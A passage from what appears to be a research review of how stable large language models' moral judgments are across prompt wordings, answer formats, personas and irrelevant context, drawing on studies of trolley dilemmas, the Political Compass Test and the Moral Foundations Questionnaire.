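Oh and Demberg then balanced the dilemmas and tested more models. Two versions of OLMo, a small open model, chose "Case 2" in 99% and 96% of dilemmas, and most of their AMCEs were close to zero. Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 still showed preferences on several attributes, but many of these differed substantially from those Takemoto had reported.

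The researchers also compared 16 formats of each dilemma on four open models. For some of these formats, the table shows the percentage of valid answers that changed from the original format.

| Change to the prompt | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2" | 53.2 | 38.3 | 36.4 | 19.8 |
| Labels swapped, texts in the same order | 65.0 | 10.0 | 38.8 | 36.7 |
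| Texts swapped, labels in the same order | 51.7 | 78.2 | 43.1 | 19.3 |
| Double bars between instruction and cases | 25.4 | 11.5 | 28.2 | 10.9 |
| "Respond with one word" turned into a question | 69.0 | 8.8 | 30.2 | 11.3 |

Mistral 7B rarely changed its choice when the options' labels moved but usually changed it when their texts moved, which suggests that it followed an option's position more than its content. Llama 3.1 70B was the most consistent model, but it gave the same answer in all 16 formats for only 12.6% of the dilemmas. The other three models each did so for at most 1.3%.

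Requiring the same answer in all 16 formats is a strict test. A model that gave its preferred answer 88% of the time, independently in each format, would pass for only 13% of dilemmas. Oh and Demberg sampled at a temperature of 0.6 and did not report how often answers flipped when the original prompt was repeated unchanged, so some of these flips may be ordinary sampling variation. The small models' flip rates of 50% or more are too high to come from sampling variation alone.

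To test whether the models could follow the task, the researchers also replaced the dilemma with a choice between killing some pedestrians and sparing them. The models answered very accurately across the formats, so the instability has something to do with the dilemmas themselves, though this easier choice also requires less reading.

Oh and Demberg conclude that earlier findings about models' moral judgments cannot be upheld. This conclusion is fair for the small models but less secure for GPT-4, which they did not test on the 16 formats. Llama 3.1 70B was also fairly consistent in saving more lives and in saving humans over pets, the two preferences that Takemoto had found most widely.

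### "No" and doing nothing

Yes-or-no questions add a complication, because "no" usually also means doing nothing. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 realistic dilemmas. In the dilemmas that set costs and benefits against moral rules, the models had a stronger omission bias than people, meaning they favoured inaction more often.

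Researchers can separate a preference for inaction from a preference for the word "no" by asking about the same choice in two opposite ways. 404 Media gives the example of a person who is on an important call when their roommate has a serious problem.

| Respondent | "Do you leave the meeting to help?" | "Do you stay in the meeting rather than help?" |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers to help | Yes | No |
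| Prefers to stay | No | Yes |
| Prefers the word "no" | No | No |

Cheung and colleagues found the omission bias again in a second study, which had 490 participants according to the preprint. They also found that, unlike people, every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no" whichever way the question was put. The researchers link both biases to the fine-tuning that turns a model into a chatbot.

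A preference for inaction that persists when the question is reworded is a real difference between models and people, though only one of degree, since people have it too. A preference for the word "no" is unrelated to the model's view of the case. A researcher who scored the model on only the first question in the table would confuse the two biases and overstate how strongly the model favours staying in the meeting.

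In a reply to this research, Huang (2026), in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*, argues that the bias towards "no" does not reflect a shift in moral judgment. "No" normally comes second in "yes or no", so a model may prefer the last option rather than the word. Huang proposes a formula for any effect of this kind:

P = σ((θ ± m) / s), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

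P is the probability that the model chooses an action, and θ can be read as the model's underlying leaning. The framing susceptibility m raises P in one version of the question and lowers it in the other. Huang calls s moral decisiveness; the smaller it is, the closer P comes to 0 or 1. With θ = 0.4, m = 1 and s = 0.5, the model chooses the action 94% of the time in one version and 23% in the other. The model's usual answer flips between the two versions whenever m is larger than θ, as it is here.

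Huang therefore recommends crossing the frames, or asking every question in every combination of order and wording. If Huang is right about the cause, this strengthens the practical warning from Cheung and colleagues' result. A user who asks for advice gets an answer that depends partly on the phrasing, whether the cause is the word or its position.

### The trolley problem in seven wordings

Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported in 2025 that OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini was "decisively more utilitarian" than GPT-4o. They raised the possibility that smarter models would become more utilitarian in general. They began their prompt with "You know the Trolley Problem. Should I pull the lever?" and asked for a yes or no answer and the number of people who would die. o1-mini answered yes in 99.2% of runs and GPT-4o in 41.5%. On a similar prompt about the footbridge, the rates were 40.1% and 0%.

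They acknowledged that they had not tried other prompts. Himmelreich (2026) tried other prompts in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, after repeating the original test with 1,000 runs for each model and dilemma. OpenAI had retired o1-mini, so he used two other reasoning models, o3-mini and o3, along with GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, which do not reason before answering.

On the trolley prompt, o3-mini answered yes in every run and GPT-4o in 30.3%, much as in the original study. GPT-4o-mini, which that study left out, answered yes in 99.2%, so a model doesn't need extended reasoning to give the utilitarian answer. On the footbridge prompt, o3-mini refused in 88.5% of runs and answered yes in only 3.4%.

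Nine days later, Himmelreich tested seven versions of the trolley prompt and four of the footbridge prompt, running each 100 times. The table shows the percentage of all responses, including refusals, that endorsed sacrificing one person to save five.

| Dilemma and wording | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | o3-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley, original | 14 | 100 | 100 | 86 |
| Trolley, "No or Yes" | 14 | 88 | 100 | 94 |
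| Trolley, case described in full | 100 | 100 | 100 | 94 |
| Trolley, described, "No or Yes" | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98 |
| Trolley, "Is it morally permissible?" | 99 | 100 | 100 | 97 |
| Trolley, "Should you?" | 38 | 100 | 100 | 96 |
| Trolley, "Should I NOT?" | 55 | 9 | 100 | 89 |
| Footbridge, original | 0 | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| Footbridge, "No or Yes" | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Footbridge, case described in full | 0 | 0 | 71 | 43 |
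| Footbridge, "Is it morally permissible?" | 0 | 92 | 53 | 9 |

When Himmelreich described the trolley problem instead of naming it, at least 94% of every model's responses favoured pulling the lever. GPT-4o's share rose from 14% to 100%. The claim that reasoning makes models more utilitarian therefore did not hold for this problem.

Changes in wording affected GPT-4o's clear answers as well as its willingness to answer. Himmelreich attributes its low score on the original prompt to refusals triggered by the request for advice, and refusals and unclear answers did make up 69% of its responses. That can't be the whole explanation, because the described version also asks "Should I pull the lever?", and GPT-4o answered it every time. When the question was "Should you pull the lever?", GPT-4o almost never evaded it, yet answered no in 59 of 100 runs.

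GPT-4o-mini, one of Himmelreich's four models, was biased towards "yes", which is another reason its perfect score on the original prompt is misleading. It still answered "yes" in 91% of runs of the "Should I NOT?" version, where "yes" meant leaving the lever alone. By contrast, most of the models Cheung and colleagues tested were biased towards "no".

The footbridge result survived in part. When Himmelreich described the case, both reasoning models endorsed pushing the man in a substantial share of runs, and the other two models never did. But when asked whether pushing him was permissible, GPT-4o-mini endorsed it far more often than either reasoning model. That question arguably changes the moral content, because an act can be permissible even if it isn't what a person *should* do. GPT-4o-mini's 92% on the permissibility question therefore doesn't strictly contradict its 0% on the other,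 and the described version gives the fairer comparison.

Himmelreich suggests that reasoning made the trolley answers more robust rather than more utilitarian. The first part of the table fits this. However, o3-mini's footbridge score ranged from 2% to 71%, mostly because it refused the short prompts and answered the longer one.

He also noticed that GPT-4o's "yes" rate on the original trolley prompt fell from 30% to 14% in the nine days between his tests, although the model version was the same. He suspects a change in OpenAI's safety filters or servers. He collected the answers to all the variants on the same day, so the drop does not undermine comparisons between them.

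### The Political Compass Test without the forced choice

The short trolley prompts show how refusals can distort a score. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found that researchers in 10 of 12 earlier papers using the Political Compass Test tried to prevent refusals by instructing the model to pick one of the four options. In January 2024, they tested ten models without such instructions, at a temperature of zero.

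Without the instruction, three of the four GPT models gave no valid answers to the 62 propositions, and the fourth gave one. Even the most compliant model, a small one from Mistral, gave valid answers to only 75.8% of them. The researchers read 100 of the invalid responses. In 95, the model stated that it could not express an opinion, and in 63 it argued both sides. Only six were outright refusals. Forcing a choice therefore replaced a common and fairly informative response with an answer the model would not otherwise have given.

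The wording used to force a choice also mattered. Röttger and colleagues tried four instructions, from a simple request for the label to a warning that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. Under all four, GPT-3.5 gave valid answers to at least 80.6% of the propositions and GPT-4 gave hardly any. The Llama 2 models complied with the plain instructions but stopped complying when the prompt mentioned bad consequences.

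To test the effect of paraphrasing, the researchers chose the two models that complied most, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5, and asked for each model's opinion in ten nearly identical ways. Both models stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant throughout, but their positions within it moved a long way. On the economic and social axes, GPT-3.5 scored (−1.5, −1.9) when asked how it "perceives" the propositions and (−3.2, −4.4) when told to "state" its opinion. That shift is larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's 2020 chart.

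Individual answers were less stable than the quadrant. Across the ten paraphrases, Mistral 7B switched between agreeing and disagreeing on 14 of the 62 propositions, and GPT-3.5 on 23. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view". At temperature zero, a tiny shift can reverse an answer if the model was almost equally likely to agree or disagree, which may explain some of these reversals. That would make them less dramatic, but such a close answer is not good evidence of an opinion either.

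When Röttger and colleagues asked for open-ended answers, which are closer to what ordinary users see, the models' positions changed again. The researchers recommend testing models on the kinds of requests users make and limiting conclusions to those uses.

*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the test on the ground that models lean in the same direction on different political questionnaires, citing a 2024 study by David Rozado. Röttger and colleagues' results also support this defence, since they stayed in the same quadrant. The defence supports a broad claim, such as that GPT-3.5 leaned left when it had to choose, but not a claim about a model's exact position or its opinion on one proposition.

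Questionnaires can also agree because their shared format biases the answers in the same way. Röttger and colleagues mention an earlier test by Hartmann and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 answered negated versions of the propositions. Its answers placed it in the same quadrant but much closer to the centre, as one would expect if part of its original score came from a tendency to agree.

### Everyday conflicts and point of view

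In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), van Nuenen and Sachdeva used longer, more realistic cases. They took 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models blamed the narrator, the other party, both or neither, or gave no verdict.

The researchers had another model rewrite each post in several ways. Small edits removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail or added an irrelevant one. One larger rewrite told the story in the third person, and another kept the first person but removed the forum's vocabulary and ended with "Am I at fault?" Two reviewers checked 100 rewritten posts, including some with other kinds of change, and agreed that the central conflict was intact in all of them.

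Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also changed the task, using a smaller sample of unaltered posts. They asked for the explanation before the verdict, moved the instructions to the system prompt (a separate message that sets up the conversation), or gave the model only the post and classified the advice it wrote. The table gives the flip rates in percent.

| Model | Three identical runs not unanimous | Small edits | Narration changed | Explanation first | Instructions in system prompt | Free advice |
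|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9 | 7.3 | 17.2 | 21 | 39 | 47 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2 | 7.1 | 22.8 | 13 | 11 | 53 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4 | 8.2 | 27.0 | 27 | 19 | 51 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8 | 7.6 | 30.2 | 30 | 21 | 69 |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that small edits change the models' answers little more than normal variation does. This understates the effect of the edits, at least for GPT-4.1, whose flip rate was nearly twice its baseline. The baseline is also higher than a like-for-like measure would be, because it counts a post as inconsistent if any one of three runs differs, while the flip rate compares a single answer with the majority.

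Changing the narration had a much larger effect, but point of view may account for only a small part of it. The third-person version changed 27.3% of verdicts, and the version that stayed in the first person changed 21.3%. Most of the changes could come from losing the forum's vocabulary or from each version's different instructions. Being an "asshole" is not quite the same as being "at fault". The researchers also concede that rewriting a story can subtly change how deliberate an act seems, which is morally relevant.

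The paper reports that changes to the task affect verdicts more than changes to the story. The comparison is uneven, because the smaller sample had a higher share of cases whose verdicts flip easily. It contained equal numbers of four verdicts, whereas more than half of the verdicts in the full set blamed the other party, and these flipped least often.

The effect of asking for free-form advice is harder to dismiss. The share of responses that blamed the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, and 21.0% contained no verdict at all. Human annotators agreed on only 66.1% of the classifications when they used all five categories, so some of the changes in verdict are classification errors. But they agreed 88.7% of the time on whether a response blamed the narrator. A model may therefore rarely blame people who ask it for help, even if it often does so when told to judge them.

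The number of answers on the scale also affects the flip rate. In 42.0% of the cases where rewriting a post changed the verdict, the narrator stayed on the same side, either to blame or cleared. A two-point scale would not have recorded these flips, and GPT-4.1 would have looked much steadier, since 72% of its flips were of this kind, compared with 22% of Qwen's.

### A rating alone or a reason first

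A model answering on a rating scale can give a number immediately or explain itself first. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, tested both approaches on 143 questions from the World Values Survey with four small open models. He also compared sampled answers with those produced by taking the most probable token at each step.

His main measure is the mean squared difference. He rescaled all ratings to run from 0 to 1, squared the gap between the model's rating and a country's average on each question, and averaged the results. By the same measure, the difference between the United States and Britain is 0.009, and between Germany and Iran it is 0.069.

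When Libovický had a Mistral model explain its answers and sampled them, the distance between its answers and Americans' answers was 0.022, about the same as between some Western countries. When he instead took the most probable tokens from the same model on the same questions, the distance was 0.188, far more than between Germany and Iran. The typical gap rose from 15% of the answer scale's length to 43%.

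Libovický recommends asking for an explanation and sampling about 100 answers, whereas most of the earlier studies he lists used one to ten. Sampling brought all four models closer to Americans on this measure. But asking for an explanation moved EuroLLM's sampled answers further away, from 0.059 to 0.125, so no single format gives the best match for every model. Choosing the format with the closest match would also assume what the study is supposed to find out.

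### People and newer models

People are inconsistent too, so a model can be as consistent as a person without being perfectly consistent. People share the omission bias, and their scores on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire change somewhat within a month. Libovický cites work by Rupprecht and colleagues in which the effects of wording on models resembled known biases in human survey answers.

But models resemble people only in part. Cheung and colleagues did not find the bias towards "no" in people. Oh and Demberg cite Tjuatja and colleagues, who found that typos and scrambled letters changed models' survey answers, although people are known to cope well with such changes. Similar inconsistency in people would also only partly excuse the models' inconsistency, since a human test that gave opposite results when its labels changed would need repair before anyone used its scores.

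Newer and larger models are steadier in some ways. Llama 3.1 70B flipped less than Llama2-7b-Chat, and o3-mini favoured pulling the lever in all seven versions of the trolley prompt, but its footbridge answers varied greatly. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found an average flip rate of 19.4% for four reasoning models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, on a smaller sample. That is only slightly below the 22–28% for ordinary models between the structured formats.

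GPT-4.1's results show particularly clearly that repeating a prompt is not enough to test stability. Of the four main models van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested, GPT-4.1 was the most consistent when they repeated a prompt, but it changed the most verdicts (39%) when they moved the instructions to the system prompt. The newest model in Himmelreich's tests, o3, dates from April 2025. Later models may do better, but showing that would require testing them on several formats rather than running one format many times.

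### What averaging hides

The most practical response is to ask each question in many ways and average the answers, as Scherrer and colleagues did with six forms. Averaging over both orders of the options cancels a preference for the first one. Averages can also support broad conclusions. For example, all ten paraphrases put Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5 in the left-libertarian quadrant of the Political Compass Test, so their average positions reasonably support saying that both leaned that way in that format.

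An average still depends on which variants the researcher includes. Across Himmelreich's seven trolley prompts, GPT-4o endorsed pulling the lever in 60% of responses on average. Averaging only the original, reversed-order and "Should you?" prompts would give 22%, and averaging only the two described versions would give 100%. Researchers have no natural population of prompts to sample from unless they have a particular use in mind and know how people phrase their questions there.

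Similar averages can also have different causes. In the footbridge case, o3-mini averages 32% over the four wordings and GPT-4o-mini averages 25%. o3-mini's average is low mainly because it often refused the two short prompts, while GPT-4o-mini's comes almost entirely from its answers about permissibility. Someone who wants to know what either model will advise needs the figure for each wording.

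Averaging over perfectly balanced variants may not reveal a model's underlying leaning. In the example of Huang's formula, the model chose the action 94% of the time in one version and 23% in the other, an average of 59%. Without the framing effect, it would choose the action 69% of the time, because σ(0.4 / 0.5) is 0.69. Another model with a weaker leaning and no framing effect could choose the action 59% of the time in both versions, so the average would not distinguish the two models.

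Averaging each item separately also removes the relations between items. Libovický measured how strongly a model's answers to different questions correlated across runs, and compared these correlations with those across people. The setup that brought the Mistral model closest to American averages had a distance of 1.62 on this measure, whereas the distances between countries ranged from 0.64 to 0.95. The model's answers correlated with one another far more strongly than people's do, which the averages did not show. Asking all the questions in one conversation may explain some of this difference.

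## Does the moral profile hold across personas, contexts and time?

Rewording an item tests whether a model gives the same answer to the same question. A stable moral profile must also hold on different days, when the model is playing different roles, at the end of long conversations and after updates, because users ask moral questions in all these conditions. A profile can stay the same under one of these changes but shift under another.

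### What one administration leaves out

Stability means that moral judgments stay the same when nothing morally relevant has changed, and there are at least four kinds. A model may get the same score on another day, rank its values in the same order across contexts, give the same judgment late in a conversation as at the start, or keep its profile after an update. Researchers have to measure at least twice to test any of these, and what they change between measurements depends on the kind of stability they are testing.

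Suppose two models rate an item from 1 to 5. One always answers 3, and the other alternates between 1 and 5. Over many runs both have a mean of 3, but the standard deviation is 0 for the first and 2 for the second. A single run yields only one rating, which isn't enough to calculate a standard deviation. Asking six different items once each doesn't solve the problem, because if the second model alternates from item to item, its mean is still 3, and the spread of its ratings could just as well come from real differences between the items.

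### Five rounds in five hours

In the 2026 conference paper *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines*, Oliver, Crawley and colleagues ran something close to the test-retest studies done with people. They had GPT-4, Claude, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok 3, Mistral and DeepSeek V3 each rate 90 of the Moral Foundations Vignettes five times, in a different order each time. They ran all five rounds within five hours, so the study did not test whether the ratings were stable from one day to the next.

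Their main statistic is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in a model's ratings that comes from consistent differences between vignettes. It was .77 for GPT-4, .76 for Claude and Grok 3, .73 for DeepSeek V3, .69 for Mistral and .51 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. They also report Cronbach's alphas of .84 to .94, which are higher because they describe the average of five rounds. The intraclass correlation gives the reliability of a single round.

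The models rated purity vignettes most consistently, with correlations from .60 to .90. For loyalty vignettes, the correlations ranged from .57 for Claude down to .05 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Such a low correlation can mean that the ratings were erratic or that the vignettes all got similar ratings. If a model rates nearly every loyalty violation 1, there is little consistent difference between vignettes, and an occasional 2 can lower the correlation a lot. Loyalty violations got the lowest average rating, 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 4, so similar ratings may partly explain the low correlations.

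Oliver and colleagues' figures show that a model kept the vignettes in roughly the same order. They are not comparable with the test-retest correlations for people on the MFQ, which show that people kept their places relative to one another. The prompt may have made the models more consistent, because it included an instruction that their responses should reflect consistent patterns of moral reasoning.

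### The case for a steady default

The broad shape of the default profile seems to hold. All six models that Oliver and colleagues tested rated violations of care and fairness as more serious than violations of the binding foundations, by 0.53 to 0.93 points. *The Staircase of Ethics* (2025) took models through dilemmas that intensified over five steps. For each foundation, every model kept the direction of its initial preference throughout. Most also kept the same overall order, with care first and loyalty last, although the strength of the preferences changed.

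Similar evidence comes from newer models. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) had ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families rate both courses of action in 18 dilemmas. The 24 rating formats differed in scale, direction and wording, and every rating came from a separate conversation. On an axis from −1 to 1, a model's position on a given dilemma typically varied by only 0.10 to 0.21 between formats, while its positions on different dilemmas covered the whole axis. When Huang asked the same models yes-or-no questions, the effects of word and position reached 0.9. A model can therefore have a fairly steady leaning that a yes-or-no question measures badly.

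This is good evidence that default answers are not random, but weaker evidence that each model has its own moral character, because nearly all models share much of what stays steady. Aksoy also found that scores on the MFQ-2 shift with the language of the prompt.

### A hundred characters answer the MFQ

A default profile describes a model with no assigned role. In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025) gave the MFQ to 15 models while each played 100 characters. Every model answered each of the 30 items ten times per character, one item per conversation, at a temperature of 0.1, for a total of 30,000 requests per model.

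The researchers separated two kinds of variation. Let μ_pq be the mean of a model's ratings of item q as persona p, and σ_pq the standard deviation of those ratings. With |P| personas and |Q| items, the average variation within a persona is

σ̄ = (1 / (|P| × |Q|)) × Σ_p Σ_q σ_pq

Moral robustness is the inverse of this, so it is high when the same character gives the same rating again:

R = 1 / σ̄

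Moral susceptibility measures how far the ratings move when the character changes. It is the standard deviation of the persona means for each item, averaged over the items, where μ̄_q is the item's mean over all personas:

τ_q = √[(1 / |P|) × Σ_p (μ_pq − μ̄_q)²]

S = (1 / |Q|) × Σ_q τ_q

The table shows these measures for the two invented models above and for a third that follows its assigned character. All three have the same overall mean.

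| Invented model | Ratings as a nurse | Ratings as a soldier | Overall mean | Variation within a persona (σ̄) | Variation between personas (S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers 3 | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Alternates | 1, 5, 1, 5 | 1, 5, 1, 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Follows the character | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 |

The next table gives results for some of the real models.

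| Model | Robustness (R) | Variation within a persona (1/R) | Susceptibility (S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 107.7 | 0.009 | 0.75 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92.0 | 0.011 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.7 | 0.036 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.5 | 0.069 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 12.9 | 0.078 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.0 | 0.100 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 9.8 | 0.103 | 0.79 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.6 | 0.218 | 0.67 |
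| Grok 4 | 3.3 | 0.302 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 3.3 | 0.306 | 0.70 |

If one of ten ratings differs from the rest by a point, the standard deviation of the ten is 0.32. One such rating in about one of every 34 persona–item pairs would produce Claude Sonnet 4.5's average standard deviation of 0.009, and one in nearly every pair would produce Grok 4's 0.30.

Model family accounted for 96% of the variation in the logarithm of robustness, and size had no consistent effect. The smaller model was more robust in the Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o pairs but less robust in the Claude pair. Susceptibility varied much less, with the highest value 1.6 times the lowest. Larger models tended to be slightly more susceptible, but the trend was not statistically significant.

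The low temperature greatly magnifies the differences in robustness. If one model splits its ratings 60–40 between 4 and 3 at a temperature of 1, and another splits them 70–30, their robustness is almost equal, at 2.0 and 2.2. At a temperature of 0.1, they would score about 8 and 69. Costa and colleagues found that the gaps between OpenAI's models also widened as the temperature fell, although the order stayed the same. They did not run this check on Claude, so its 33-fold advantage over the least robust models may be much smaller at the temperatures people normally use.

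The researchers suggest that robustness comes mainly from post-training, the stage at which companies fine-tune a model's behaviour, and susceptibility from the earlier training on large amounts of text. This is plausible but untested, since they did not compare any model before and after post-training. Models in a family share much of their training text as well as their post-training. Family also accounted for 54% of the variation in susceptibility. This was not statistically significant, but with only 15 models, that does not show that family has no effect.

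The two measures were almost uncorrelated (−0.03), so high robustness doesn't mean that a model ignores its persona. Some personas had large effects. One raised the average authority score across models from 2.55 to 4.58 and the purity score from 1.95 to 4.40, while another lowered purity to 1.02.

### One respondent or a population of characters?

These results raise the question of what counts as a respondent. If the model is one respondent, variation between runs is measurement error. More runs give a more precise estimate of its score but do not increase the number of respondents. Cronbach's alpha then loses its usual meaning, because it depends on differences between respondents.

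If researchers instead treat the model as a population of characters, the personas are the respondents and the variation between them is part of the result. They can calculate an alpha, run a factor analysis or compare the spread of the model's answers with that of people's. But the average depends on which characters are on the list, just as a survey's average depends on whom it samples. Costa and colleagues' 100 personas are not a random sample of the roles that users assign.

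The population reading also allows a rough comparison with real people. The standard deviations and alphas from the Norwegian panel imply that people's ratings of a single item have a standard deviation of about 1.2. The equivalent figure for the hundred personas was 0.66 to 1.04, so they differed from each other less than the Norwegians did. The true gap is probably smaller, because part of the human spread is momentary error, and averaging over ten ratings removes most of that error from the persona figures.

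Whether to treat a model as one respondent or as a population of characters depends on the claim. Most people who ask a chatbot for advice have not given it a character, so its default answers are the ones that matter to them, and the model can be treated as one respondent. A company that runs role-playing characters needs to know about the whole population of characters.

### Moving a profile towards Norwegians

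Andersen and Dichas tried to move models' moral profiles towards that of a particular population. They gave six open models the Norwegian MFQ and first checked whether the models were responding to the items' content. Three failed the two attention items. Their average scores were close to people's only because their ratings were flat or stayed near the middle of the scale regardless of the item. A fourth, Qwen3-8B, passed with 99% probability on the normal scale but only about 30% when the researchers reversed the numbers.

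To compare a model with the panel, they used the squared Mahalanobis distance,

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

where x is the model's five foundation scores, μ the Norwegian averages and Σ the matrix of variances and covariances among Norwegians. A gap counts for less if people themselves vary a lot in that direction. The researchers averaged each model's scores over the normal and reversed scales, which had given quite different distances. Gemma 4 then had a d² of 3.65 and Qwen3-14B 6.26.

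They next told the models to answer as an adult Norwegian on a web panel. This reduced d² by 44% for Gemma 4, to 2.05, and by 62% for Qwen3-14B, to 2.37. For Qwen3-8B, d² fell by 77% on the normal scale alone, and the model now also passed the attention check on the reversed scale. The persona changed how this model read the scale as well as the scores it gave.

Andersen and Dichas call the persona neutral because it contained no information about the panel's scores, but it described the respondent as having a moderate moral outlook typical of Norwegians. The word "moderate" alone could pull ratings towards the middle of the scale, where the Norwegian averages are.

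A smaller distance also doesn't make a model more like a Norwegian. The people in the sample have an average d² of about 5, the number of foundations. So even before it was given the persona, Gemma 4 was closer to the Norwegian average than a typical Norwegian is, and the persona moved it closer. The researchers point out that each model contributes a single point to compare with the human distribution, not a population.

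They also tried activation steering, which alters a model's internal activity instead of its prompt. They recorded the difference in activity between a sentence about loyalty and one about betrayal, then added a multiple of it at one layer while the model answered. In Gemma 4, this raised loyalty by 5.7 points on the 6-to-36 scale, but it also raised purity by 5.9 and authority by 8.4. Subtracting the difference also raised loyalty slightly, yet d² on the normal scale fell from 5.42 to 1.87. Pushing the model towards betrayal therefore brought its profile nearer the Norwegian average, so a short distance from that average can mean little.

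### Stories that shouldn't matter

Abdulhai and colleagues placed random book dialogue before the MFQ. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) instead chose passages for their emotional tone. They took 30 short first-person stories from a psychological database, ten positive, ten neutral and ten negative, and rewrote them in the second person. A positive story might describe a picnic, and a negative one a foul smell. The team left out events that might reasonably excuse someone from a duty, such as a death in the family.

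The researchers put each story before the MoralChoice scenarios and introduced the scenario with the word "Later". They then measured the probability of the action that follows the moral rule, a_f, relative to the one that breaks it, a_v:

p(a_f) / (p(a_f) + p(a_v))

Negative stories made the models less likely to follow the rules. The largest drop, over 30 percentage points, was in Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, in scenarios where one action was clearly better. Most of that drop came from the presence of a story rather than its emotion. Compared with neutral stories, negative ones changed the probability by at most slightly over 10 points in any model, and even positive stories made Llama less likely to follow the rules.

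Shaw and colleagues also asked the models to judge other people. After negative stories, Qwen3-4B was over 20 points more likely to call an everyday act wrong. GPT-4.1, the only large model in the study, showed no significant change in these judgments, but negative stories did make it less likely to follow rules in the clear-cut MoralChoice scenarios. *Bad company corrupts good morals* (2026) also reports that negative stories lowered several models' accuracy on multiple-choice moral questions.

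Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably reduce the effect, and increased it in two models. Reasoning before answering reduced the effect without removing it. In one case, Qwen3-4B's written reasoning included speculation about whether an earlier experience might have put the user in a bad mood. The model seems to have been predicting what an irritated person would do rather than judging what anyone should do.

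### Facts that should matter

A judgment ought to change when a morally relevant fact changes. Sauter and Schirmer added three kinds of detail to the MoralChoice scenarios that psychologists know to shift human judgments. One made the benefit of breaking the rule explicit, another described suffering vividly, and the third replaced a stranger with someone close, such as a family member. They define the contextual preference shift as

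CPS = p(a* | changed scenario) − p(a* | original scenario)

where a* is the action that breaks the rule. Nearly all 22 models became more likely to break it, usually by 5 to 15 percentage points. Models that were strict in the original scenarios shifted about as much as the others. Among newer releases, sensitivity had increased in open models but decreased in those from OpenAI and Anthropic.

The researchers also surveyed 132 people on 20 of the scenarios. People's answers shifted most when the person affected was close to them (12.2 points), then for vivid suffering (10.5) and explicit benefits (8.3). For most models, explicit benefits had the largest effect. Models that agreed with people on the original scenarios did not necessarily respond to the changes as people did. Conversely, OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B matched the human majority in only 35% of the original scenarios, but its shifts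 for vivid suffering correlated with people's at .61.

Such shifts may or may not be improvements. A greater benefit can be a good reason to break a rule, but a more graphic description of the same suffering is less clearly one. The right choice can also depend on a person's role, since favouring one's family may be right for a parent but wrong for a judge.

### Telling responsiveness from instability

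A changed answer is ambiguous by itself, so a test needs controls. Researchers can repeat the original prompt to measure ordinary variation, then add an irrelevant detail of similar length in the same place. They can also add relevant facts that should push the answer in opposite directions. The table shows the probability of breaking a rule for three invented models.

| Invented model | Original | Repeated | Irrelevant detail | Fact in favour of breaking the rule | Fact against |
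|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsive | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Moved by any added text | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Rigid | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The first two models have the same contextual preference shift of 0.15, but only the first responds to the facts. Sauter and Schirmer meant all their additions to favour breaking the rule, and they acknowledge that they had no control with irrelevant changes. This matters because irrelevant text can also change a model's answers. When Shaw and colleagues put a neutral story before MoralChoice scenarios, it changed Llama 3.2 3B's answers more than relevant details usually changed those of Sauter and Schirmer's models. Irrelevant text may affect larger models less, but separating its effect from that of relevant details requires running both tests on the same model.

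Such tests also need to distinguish close cases from clear ones. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that verdicts on Reddit conflicts flipped most in cases where a model's verdict already varied when they repeated the same prompt. People waver over close cases too, so reversals in clear cases, like those in Shaw and colleagues' study, are a more serious sign of instability.

### Late in a conversation

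Asking several moral questions in one conversation seems to change models' answers only modestly. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) gave 19 model configurations questions about healthcare cases, either together or in separate conversations. The largest average difference on any question was 0.39 points on a five-point scale, and no model shifted in the same direction on every question.

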